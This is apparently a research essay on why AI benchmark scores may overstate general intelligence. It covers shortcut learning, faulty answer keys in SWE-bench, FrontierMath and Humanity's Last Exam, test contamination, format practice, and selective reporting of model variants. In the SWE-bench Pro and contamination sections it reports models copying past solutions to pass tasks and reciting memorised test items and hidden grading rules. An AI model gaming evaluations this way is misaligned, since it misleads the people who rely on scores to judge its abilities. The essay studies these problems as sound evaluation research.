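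Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested one of these models more strictly in *Back to Square One*. It got 89.7 percent of the sentences right, but its score fell to 79.4 percent when they gave credit only for solving both twins. Guessing would give 25 percent on that measure. They also deleted the two nouns from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and asked which of the two was meant. People should not be able to answer that reliably, yet the model solved both twins in 40.4 percent of pairs. Some of the success came from associations that the designers had missed. In one item, either a man's broken ankles or his crutches will soon be "unnecessary", and crutches are the likelier guess regardless of the rest of the sentence.

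Elazar and colleagues concluded that the apparent progress came mostly from training on similar items, and that without it all the models they tried performed at random. Their own numbers don't quite support this. On the original challenge, the best model without such training solved 57.6 percent of the pairs, and 54.8 percent after sentences with known associations were removed. Every model fell below chance only on WinoGrande, whose sentences they admit may be less natural. When words were missing in the deletion test, the trained model kept about 15 of the 54 points by which it had beaten guessing, so shortcuts explain part of its success, but it is less clear what explains the rest.

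Kocijan and colleagues concluded more broadly that solving Winograd schemas is not a stand-in for common sense, let alone intelligence. They cited nonsensical answers from the language models of the time, which are little evidence about the systems of 2026. But the original inference was flawed regardless of those examples. Experts believed that the task required common sense because they couldn't think of another way to do it. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the test's creators in a February 2011 email that clever engineers would find ways to solve this narrow problem without solving the problem of understanding.

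Researchers call this kind of success shortcut learning. A system learns a cue that happens to go with the right answer in the test but isn't what the test was meant to measure. The post on the *Nature* headline gives the example of a system that classified photographs of skin growths partly by whether they included a ruler, because photographs of malignant growths were more likely to include one.

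### Examinations made for people

Branford and Kraft cite a March 2023 Forbes headline that GPT-4 had beaten 90 percent of the lawyers trying to pass the bar exam. When a person passes the exam, that is good evidence of abilities the exam doesn't cover. Someone who can answer questions on contract law can almost certainly remember what a client said that morning, notice that a page is missing from a document, and admit to not knowing something. Examiners can therefore assume these abilities without testing them.

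A machine may have one of these abilities without the others. Vocabulary tests are a fair guide to how well people read, but a dictionary program would get full marks on one and still be unable to follow a story. Bean and colleagues give a less extreme example, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A student who solves these problems can be trusted to multiply two long numbers on paper, given time. When Bean and colleagues were writing in 2025, language models still struggled with larger numbers, so a high score on AIME problems did not show that a model could do the same mathematics with such numbers. Examiners testing people also have no reason to repeat a question in different wordings, but language models were known to be sensitive to wording.

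The evidence connecting a pass on the bar exam with good legal work was gathered from people, and researchers have to gather it again from models. Until they do, a pass shows that a model can answer bar exam questions, but not whether it would do legal work well or badly. A researcher could give forty models both the exam and a set of real legal tasks, and see whether the exam scores predict the quality of the work.

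### Checks a judge can ask for

Deleting part of the question, as Elazar and colleagues did, is one of the easiest checks. For a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can show the system the options without the question. If there are four options and the system scores 45 percent, the wording of the options must hint at the answers, or the system must recognise them from its training data. A score near 25 percent is reassuring but doesn't prove that the test is sound, since a shortcut may depend on the question and the options together.

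Another check is to change details of a test item that should not affect whether a system can solve it. The best-known example, GSM-Symbolic (2024), gives GSM8K problems new names and numbers. A system that can solve a problem about a baker should also solve it when the baker becomes a florist who sells 14 bouquets. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites GSM-Symbolic among several studies in which rephrasing a question or changing a name shifted scores drastically. Those results concern models from 2024 or before, and newer models may be more or less consistent. A developer who claims that a current system reasons generally should therefore publish its scores on the original and altered items side by side.

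The size of the drop needs care. New numbers can make a problem harder as arithmetic, so the altered items should be matched in difficulty. The method of scoring matters too. Elazar and colleagues propose giving each group of related items the score of its worst member:

$$\text{groupScore}(x_i) = \min_j f(x_{ij})$$

Here x with the subscripts i and j is version j of item i, and f is the score on that version, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The rule is good at exposing a system that gets one version right by luck or association, but it also heavily penalizes occasional slips. A system that solves each version 90 percent of the time, independently, would solve all ten versions of a problem only about 35 percent of the time. People slip too, so it is fair to compare the system's score with the scores of people who answer the same groups of items.

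A stronger check is a task so unusual that familiar patterns of text lead away from the right answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) built such tasks from invented languages, giving the models a description of each language's rules but no examples. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper, and many people now use it for the view that language models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together.

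In one experiment, every prompt listed the same letter pairs, which are very rare in English. Some prompts asked for a story in a new language built from these pairs, and others asked for a story in ordinary English. If models merely echoed the prompt, the rare pairs would be about equally common in both kinds of story. In GPT-4o's median story, rare pairs made up 57 percent of all letter pairs when it was asked to use the new language, and 0.2 percent when it was only shown the list. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference. In a harder task, some models produced the exact correct translation even though it shared no characters with the prompt.

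This is good evidence against the view that every success of a language model must come from surface patterns, and anyone who dismisses all benchmark scores on that ground gives them too little weight. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models can follow such rules. For most tasks they counted movement in the predicted direction as success, even where the output was far from perfect, and they did not test the leading systems of 2026. The study also does not show how any system earned its score on another benchmark, because a model that can follow an abstract rule may still answer a badly built test by association.

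### Whether tests with the same name agree

A judge with scores from many models can also check directly whether tests of the same ability rank the models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property their makers said they measured, and compared how they ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities and the tests measured them well, the rankings from two reasoning tests would agree more closely than those from a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

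Desai and colleagues tried to predict which individual questions each model would get right. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions that assumed one underlying ability with predictions that assumed two. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, assuming two abilities improved accuracy by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. By this measure, the reasoning tests differed from one another slightly more than they differed from the knowledge tests.

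In a statistical comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, using the same format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by another model) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept.

BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, seems closer to a test of reasoning. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what follows from the text. Rankings of models by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

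The overlap between reasoning and knowledge may reflect model size rather than general intelligence. Psychologists infer a general factor from the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, and the overlap could be read as evidence of a similar factor in models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such a dominant factor. Kearns, who tried to measure construct validity with a formal model, analysed a set of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor in them looked like a stand-in for model size. Larger models tend to do better at most things, including recall, so a common factor among them need not be the flexible ability that the word "intelligence" suggests.

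The proposed remedy is to put size and ability in separate places:

$$\text{model size} \rightarrow \text{capabilities} \rightarrow \text{benchmark scores} + \text{measurement error}$$

Psychologists' statistical models of human ability leave out size, because people have nothing equivalent to the size of an AI model. Computer scientists do use size to predict performance, but they leave out measurement error and so treat the quirks of a particular test as ability. Kearns fitted a model that includes both to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test scores. It described the data better than the psychologists' approach and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the computer scientists' approach.

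That helps separate abilities from test quirks, but it requires scores from many models, and someone still has to decide what to call the resulting abilities. For a single new system, a judge can more simply look at how the supporting tests differ. Ten multiple-choice tests that rank models in nearly the same order add little to one another, even if they are named after ten different abilities. A test in another format, with tasks that were hard for earlier models for a different reason, would add more.

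## Checking that the tasks and answer keys are sound

A benchmark can test the right ability and still grade answers incorrectly. The benchmarks behind current claims of general intelligence are especially prone to this because they are deliberately difficult and few people can check their answers. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found faults in a large share of the items in several well-known benchmarks.

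### How a faulty item moves the score

A task that asks for a program to sort a list of customers by name can be flawed in several ways. If the instructions don't say whether "de Souza" belongs under D or S, a programmer who makes a reasonable choice may still fail. The answer key may be wrong. The checking program may require something that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular name for a function. The checks may also be too weak. For example, if they only use a list that is already in order, a program that returns the list unchanged will pass.

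Ambiguous tasks, wrong answer keys and unstated requirements lower the scores of solvers who do good work. They can also favour a system that has seen the expected answer, since it can reproduce the reading or name that earns the point. Weak checks let bad work pass, which raises scores. One benchmark may contain all of these faults, so nobody can tell from the total alone whether it is too high or too low.

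Tasks that reject correct work put a limit on the honest score. Suppose they make up a share b of the benchmark. A system that solves a share s of the other tasks, and gets past a share g of the faulty ones through luck, guesswork or memory, scores

$$\text{score} = s(1-b) + gb.$$

A solver that passes every sound task and no faulty ones (s = 1, g = 0) scores 1 − b. Any higher score must include passes on faulty tasks, where correct work is not enough to pass.

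### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, tests whether a system can repair software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or request for a feature, and the code change that resolved it. The system gets the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other checks that everything else still works. The system has no access to the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

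The projects' developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, so a different but equally good change can fail them. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. The auditors took 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these 138 tasks.

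In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, models had to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data goes where. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a good repair with a different function name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One such task came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The issue given to the models describes only one of these faults, and models that fixed it often failed the tests for the other two.

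The 82 faulty tasks (59.4 percent of 138) make up 16.4 percent of the full 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, an honest solver could pass at most 418 tasks, or 83.6 percent. The best score at the time of the audit was already close to that. A system that scored 95 percent would have passed 475 tasks, including at least 57 of the faulty ones. Skill at repairing software would therefore not fully explain a score near 100 percent.

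GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and an obvious possible explanation is that it remembered them from training. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the statement that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might have known that too, so this example alone is weak evidence that the model had seen the task.

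A more direct check gave stronger evidence of memorization. OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per task, to draw out details that they could know only from training. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models questioned could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new rule for valid usernames and the exact lines that the repair had changed. OpenAI gives examples rather than a count, so readers can't calculate how many points the models gained from memory.

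A system might also score above the limit of about 84 percent. OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have passed some of them occasionally, since the audit covered any task it did not solve consistently. A system that has learned the conventions of these 12 projects may guess the function name that their developers chose. The auditors may also have been too strict. Even so, a score of 95 percent would require passing at least 70 percent of the faulty tasks. That is hard to believe if the tests depend on unstated names, but more plausible if many of the tasks are only slightly vague. A developer who reports such a score could help settle the matter by giving separate results for the faulty tasks and the rest.

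### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks also come from the history of real software projects, but are longer. Models questioned in the same way had shown fewer signs of having memorised its tasks, and none had reproduced a complete repair word for word.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code before a researcher made the final judgment, which left 200 tasks classed as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the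 tasks are broken.

By that estimate, at least ten percentage points of the best score, 80.3 percent, come from broken tasks. But some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes, and a perfect solver loses no points on those. Weak tests were the fault the engineers named most often on 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Setting these tasks aside gives a fairer limit on a perfect solver's score.

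| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly because the tests are too weak | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks that block correct work | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score without passing any of those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Blocking tasks that a system at 80.3% must have passed | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The two reviews now nearly agree, and the best score is only four or five points above the limit. A system that solved all the non-blocking tasks would need to pass only 15 to 20 percent of the blocking ones to reach that score, and good guesses might explain that. If it solved 95 percent of the non-blocking tasks, it would need to pass about a third of the blocking ones, which is harder to explain by guessing. The score is suspicious, but it does not prove that anything improper happened.

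According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models got around the tasks by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test for this reason. OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so an outside audit of the same tasks would be valuable.

### Answer keys that few people can check

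FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The AI system being tested submits a short program that returns an answer, and it gets a point only if the answer matches the key, so a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Early on, Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, which is 42 percent of the original 350.

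A random sample should give a fair estimate, so the jump from 5 to 42 percent suggests that the early reviewers missed most of the errors. This is plausible, because a reviewer with an hour can check whether a solution reads well but can't redo a problem that takes a day. If an AI system solves the problem independently and gets a different answer, the reviewer knows to recheck that problem.

The correction raised scores across the board, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. If a third of the old problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67 percent. Anyone who saw models level off there and concluded that they had reached the limits of machine reasoning would have been misled by the answer key. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which raises a separate question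 about overfitting.)

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has a similar problem, partly because of how its makers selected the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects, each accepted only if leading models failed to answer it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published a later version in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It reports that more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, and that human reviewers chose the final set from those. It also warns that a high score would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence.

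This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the 70,000 attempts were all different questions and 5 percent of them, or 3,500, had a wrong key. If nearly all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 27 percent of the 13,000. The human reviewers would then have to catch them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

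The best-known check came from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used one of these agents and independent experts to examine the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Published research contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, and the remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18 percent. The rate depends a good deal on how strictly a checker judges the many answers that are open to interpretation.

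In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The original answer key for one revised question placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the eye-movement nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem.

These figures do not mean that almost three-quarters of the exam was wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation for an answer, which does not affect the score, and the uncertain group includes questions that the team lacked the expertise to judge. The revisions still raised models' scores on the whole exam by about 8 to 12 points. On questions whose wording or answer had changed, scores rose from 8–20 percent to 43–52 percent.

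The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. Evaluators had asked each model how sure it was of its answers and compared this with how often it was right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's error on this measure fell from 63 to 28. Much of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the old key had marked wrong.

The new keys also need some caution because the human experts who made the final decisions saw proposed repairs and models' answers during the process. If several models shared a mistake and the experts accepted it, the new key would count that mistake as correct. The higher scores therefore aren't independent proof that the corrections are right.

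### The bias of auditing only failures

Starting with the items that models fail saves a lot of work, because wrong keys and overly strict tests show up there. But an audit of failures finds only errors that lowered the score. Let p be the share of items a system passed, u the share of those passes that it did not deserve, and v the share of its failures in which the work was actually right. The score it deserves is

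$$T = p(1-u) + (1-p)v.$$

An auditor who checks only the failures can estimate how much correct work was marked wrong, but assumes that no bad work passed. Suppose a system scores 80 percent and half of its failures turn out to be correct work. Correcting only those failures raises the score to 90 percent. If a tenth of the passes were also bad work, the correct score is 82 percent.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified had this bias, since it covered only the tasks that o3 struggled with and left out the other 362. The screening in 2024 had also targeted faults that make models look worse than they are. Both checks could therefore have missed weak tests. If weak tests were as common in Verified as in SWE-bench Pro, where the audit did look for them, they would affect between 20 and 47 of its tasks.

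Auditors can also overestimate v by assuming that a model would have passed every broken item it failed if the item had been sound. Failing a broken item doesn't show whether the model could solve a corrected version. After Zhai and colleagues repaired the faulty questions and answers in HLE, the models still got about half of the repaired items wrong.

A better audit draws items at random from both passes and failures, without telling the auditors which are which. At least two people solve or assess each item before seeing the official answer or any model's answer, and they report how often they disagree. For programming tasks, they can run the tests on several correct solutions written in different ways, which should all pass, and on some deliberately incomplete ones, which should all fail. Even a modest sample is informative. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen items are faulty, the rate for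 the whole benchmark is probably between 12 and 28 percent, provided the auditors can recognise faults.

Models' confidence can help reviewers choose which questions to check. Zhai and colleagues found that models' average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after the team repaired a badly worded question, so unusually low confidence may be a sign of bad wording. Low confidence is less useful for finding wrong answer keys, because a model can be confident and correct when the key is wrong.

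### Whether the ranking survives

A common reply to these audits is that every system took the same faulty test, so the best system still ranks first. Some evidence supports this. The FrontierMath corrections left the ranking broadly similar, and on the full HLE no model in the main comparison by Zhai and colleagues overtook another. If a share b of the items is marked wrong for every system, every score shrinks by the same factor, 1 − b, and the order can't change.

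That holds only if the faults affect all systems equally, and on HLE they affected some slightly more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points from the corrections and Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8, so the gap between them narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. A wrong key can also make every system appear to score below humans when it actually scores above them, or the reverse, without changing the systems' order.

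A system that remembers the expected solutions to faulty tasks can outrank a better system. Suppose system A solves 95 percent of the 418 other tasks in SWE-bench Verified and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 79.4 percent. System B solves only 90 percent of those 418 tasks but remembers the expected solution to half of the faulty ones, and scores 83.4 percent. B scores four points higher although it is worse at repairing software. The risk is greatest among the leading systems, which have solved almost all the sound tasks and differ mainly in how many faulty ones they pass.

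## Checking for overfitting and leaked test questions

Even when every task and answer key in a benchmark is sound, a system may do worse on new questions of the same kind. This has four common causes, and each produces different evidence.

The system's training data may have included test questions, which researchers call contamination. If the system memorised them, it scores higher on those questions and can sometimes recite them.

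Developers may have trained the system on many questions of the same kind without using any from the test. A model that has practised on a hundred thousand multiple-choice questions will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that has never seen the format. It will also do well on multiple-choice questions it hasn't seen, so a new set of questions won't reveal the advantage. Evaluators can detect it by giving the other model the same practice and comparing the scores again.

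Developers may also have tried many versions of a system on the same test and kept every change that raised the score. Some of those changes help only with that test's questions, so part of the gain disappears on a newly made test, even though the system can't recite any of the original questions or answers.

A company may test many variants of a model and report only the best score. Luck then inflates the reported score even if all the variants are equally good, and the excess tends to vanish when the top-scoring variant is retested on new questions.

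### Memorised questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways that test questions get into training data. Web crawlers copy the benchmark's files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Datasets for teaching models to follow instructions may contain similar items, and some developers include test questions on purpose. Developers often filter their data by looking for sequences of words that also appear in the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

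A more careful check also looks for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items in this way. But such a check covers only the data a team examines, and a team that builds on another company's model also inherits whatever that model was already trained on.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaks in four public base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the correct answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

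Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. In one programming problem it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1 percent of HumanEval and 0.8 percent of GSM8K. For all four models, 13 or 14 percent of WinoGrande items appeared to have leaked, but the test's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can write one after seeing the other.

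Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2 to 17.2, and the remaining 17.2 points all come from the 19.9 percent of questions that it did not recite. It therefore got about 86 percent of the unrecited questions right, compared with about 92 percent of the recited ones. If the unrecited questions were new to it and about as hard as the rest, memorization added only about five points to its total. But memorization can also help with questions that a model does not recite, so the true figure may be much larger. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that the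 test leaked, but much weaker evidence of how much the leak raised the score.

The makers of most leading systems don't release their base models, so outsiders can't run this experiment on them and have to look for less direct signs. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) looked for contamination by hiding one of a question's answer options and asking the model to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden option more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests some contamination, but the older benchmarks may simply have more options that anyone could guess from a pattern, such as the number that follows 10, 20 and 30.

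Another sign is that a model knows the hidden marking rules. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models computer tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When Qin and colleagues had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it included the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check for all four voices, although the task doesn't mention them. Harmony textbooks also give standard vocal ranges, so this example alone is not conclusive. Across 66 tasks, the model listed apparent hidden rules in 34, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. However, the newer model may be better at guessing what a test would check, and the counts come from an automatic judge.

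Qin and colleagues also cite a report by Schaeffer and Räuker that has not been peer reviewed. In it, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule when the instructions were edited to contradict it. Guessing is a poor explanation for this, because a model that was only good at guessing should have followed the new instructions.

### Fresh copies of old tests

A new test made in the same way as the old one can reveal overfitting even when a model doesn't recite any test questions. In a classic experiment, reported in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For the new ImageNet set of 10,000 pictures, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals and paid online workers to select them under the original instructions. They then ran both the old and new tests on models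 from about a decade of research.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

L is the error rate, S is the old test and S′ is the new one. D and D′ are the populations of pictures that S and S′ were drawn from. The first part is the effect of tuning models to the old test, the second is any difference between the two populations, and the third is chance in the choice of new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way.

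To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues looked at the order in which the models appeared. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same pictures, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. On ImageNet the relationship was

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2,$$

with both accuracies in percent. Each point gained on the old test was therefore worth 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69. The ranking also stayed almost the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover nearly the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest candidates.

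This is reassuring about progress but not about claims of human-level performance, because a small difference in how workers selected pictures changed every score by more than ten points. A change that large could easily move a system across a human baseline.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

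They also tried to match the difficulty of the old problems. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. A model's lower score on the new set was therefore unlikely to be due to harder problems.

The most affected models scored 8 percent lower on the new problems than on the old test, and nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test tended to drop more, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop, and even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 percent lower but still solved more than half of them.

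Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores held up. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for the company to have filtered the data carefully for only that model.

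If they are right, the result is less reassuring for harder tests. Memorized answers can add points only on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 95 percent of a test without having seen it can gain at most 5 points from a leak, while one that can solve 40 percent can gain up to 60. The tests behind current claims of general intelligence were mostly very hard when they appeared, so leaks could have raised scores much more on them than on school arithmetic.

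The nearest recent equivalent is MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026. It takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and makes small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues ran two 2026 models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell 15.8 points, from 83.8 percent on the original tasks to 68.0 percent on the modified ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell 13.3 points to 62.5 percent.

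These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study, but they are harder to interpret. MaxxBench alters old tasks instead of supplying new ones of the same kind, and an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone. In the ImageNet experiment, every model's score fell by a similar amount, mainly because the new pictures were harder. Similar drops in two models therefore aren't enough to tell overfitting from added difficulty. It would help to know how much longer the modified tasks take people, and whether models that had never seen the originals also score lower on the modified versions.

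### Practice on the same kind of task

A fresh copy of a test cannot detect an advantage that comes from practising its format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this advantage by giving every model the same practice. They took 56 base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after it. Around that time, technical reports began to mention question-and-answer data in early training. The comparison used this equation:

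$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

A is a model's accuracy and C is the amount of computation used to train it. The constant r is the accuracy of random guessing, c_e is the point at which models start to beat guessing, α is how quickly they improve after that, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

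Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead on both tests fell to about half a point, which was not statistically significant, because the older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little.

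The researchers also checked whether practice could produce such a lead. Older models given one round of the same material beat their untrained versions by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the gaps between older and newer models. Newer models had no clear lead on the standard versions of two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of grade-school questions, not Chollet's puzzles). Those versions score a model by which answer it rates most likely to follow the question. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models did better than the older ones. The questions hadn't changed, so memorizing them is unlikely to explain the difference.

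The result undermines the inference that a newer model knows more, or reasons better, because it beats an older one of similar size. It does not mean that models stopped improving, because those trained with more computation still scored higher after all the models had been given practice. The result covers only fairly small models from before 2025.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating. Even practice on a million school mathematics problems doesn't weaken a company's claim that its system can solve them, as long as the system solves new ones. However, the amount of practice is central to a claim of general intelligence in Chollet's sense. A judge can ask for results from models with equal practice, but usually only the maker of a closed system can provide them.

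### The best of many variants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and chooses the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests. They found that some companies had tested many variants privately and then published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

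Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that the measured score of each differs from its true level by a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a variant has about a 97.7 percent chance of landing less than two standard errors above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977 to the power of 27, or about 54 percent, so the best one lands higher than that almost half the time. Its average excess is

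$$E[\max] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 27\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.0\,\sigma,$$

where σ is the standard error, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the share of the curve below x. The best of 27 equally good variants is therefore expected to land about two standard errors too high. The same calculation gives 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

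To test this effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 percent margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

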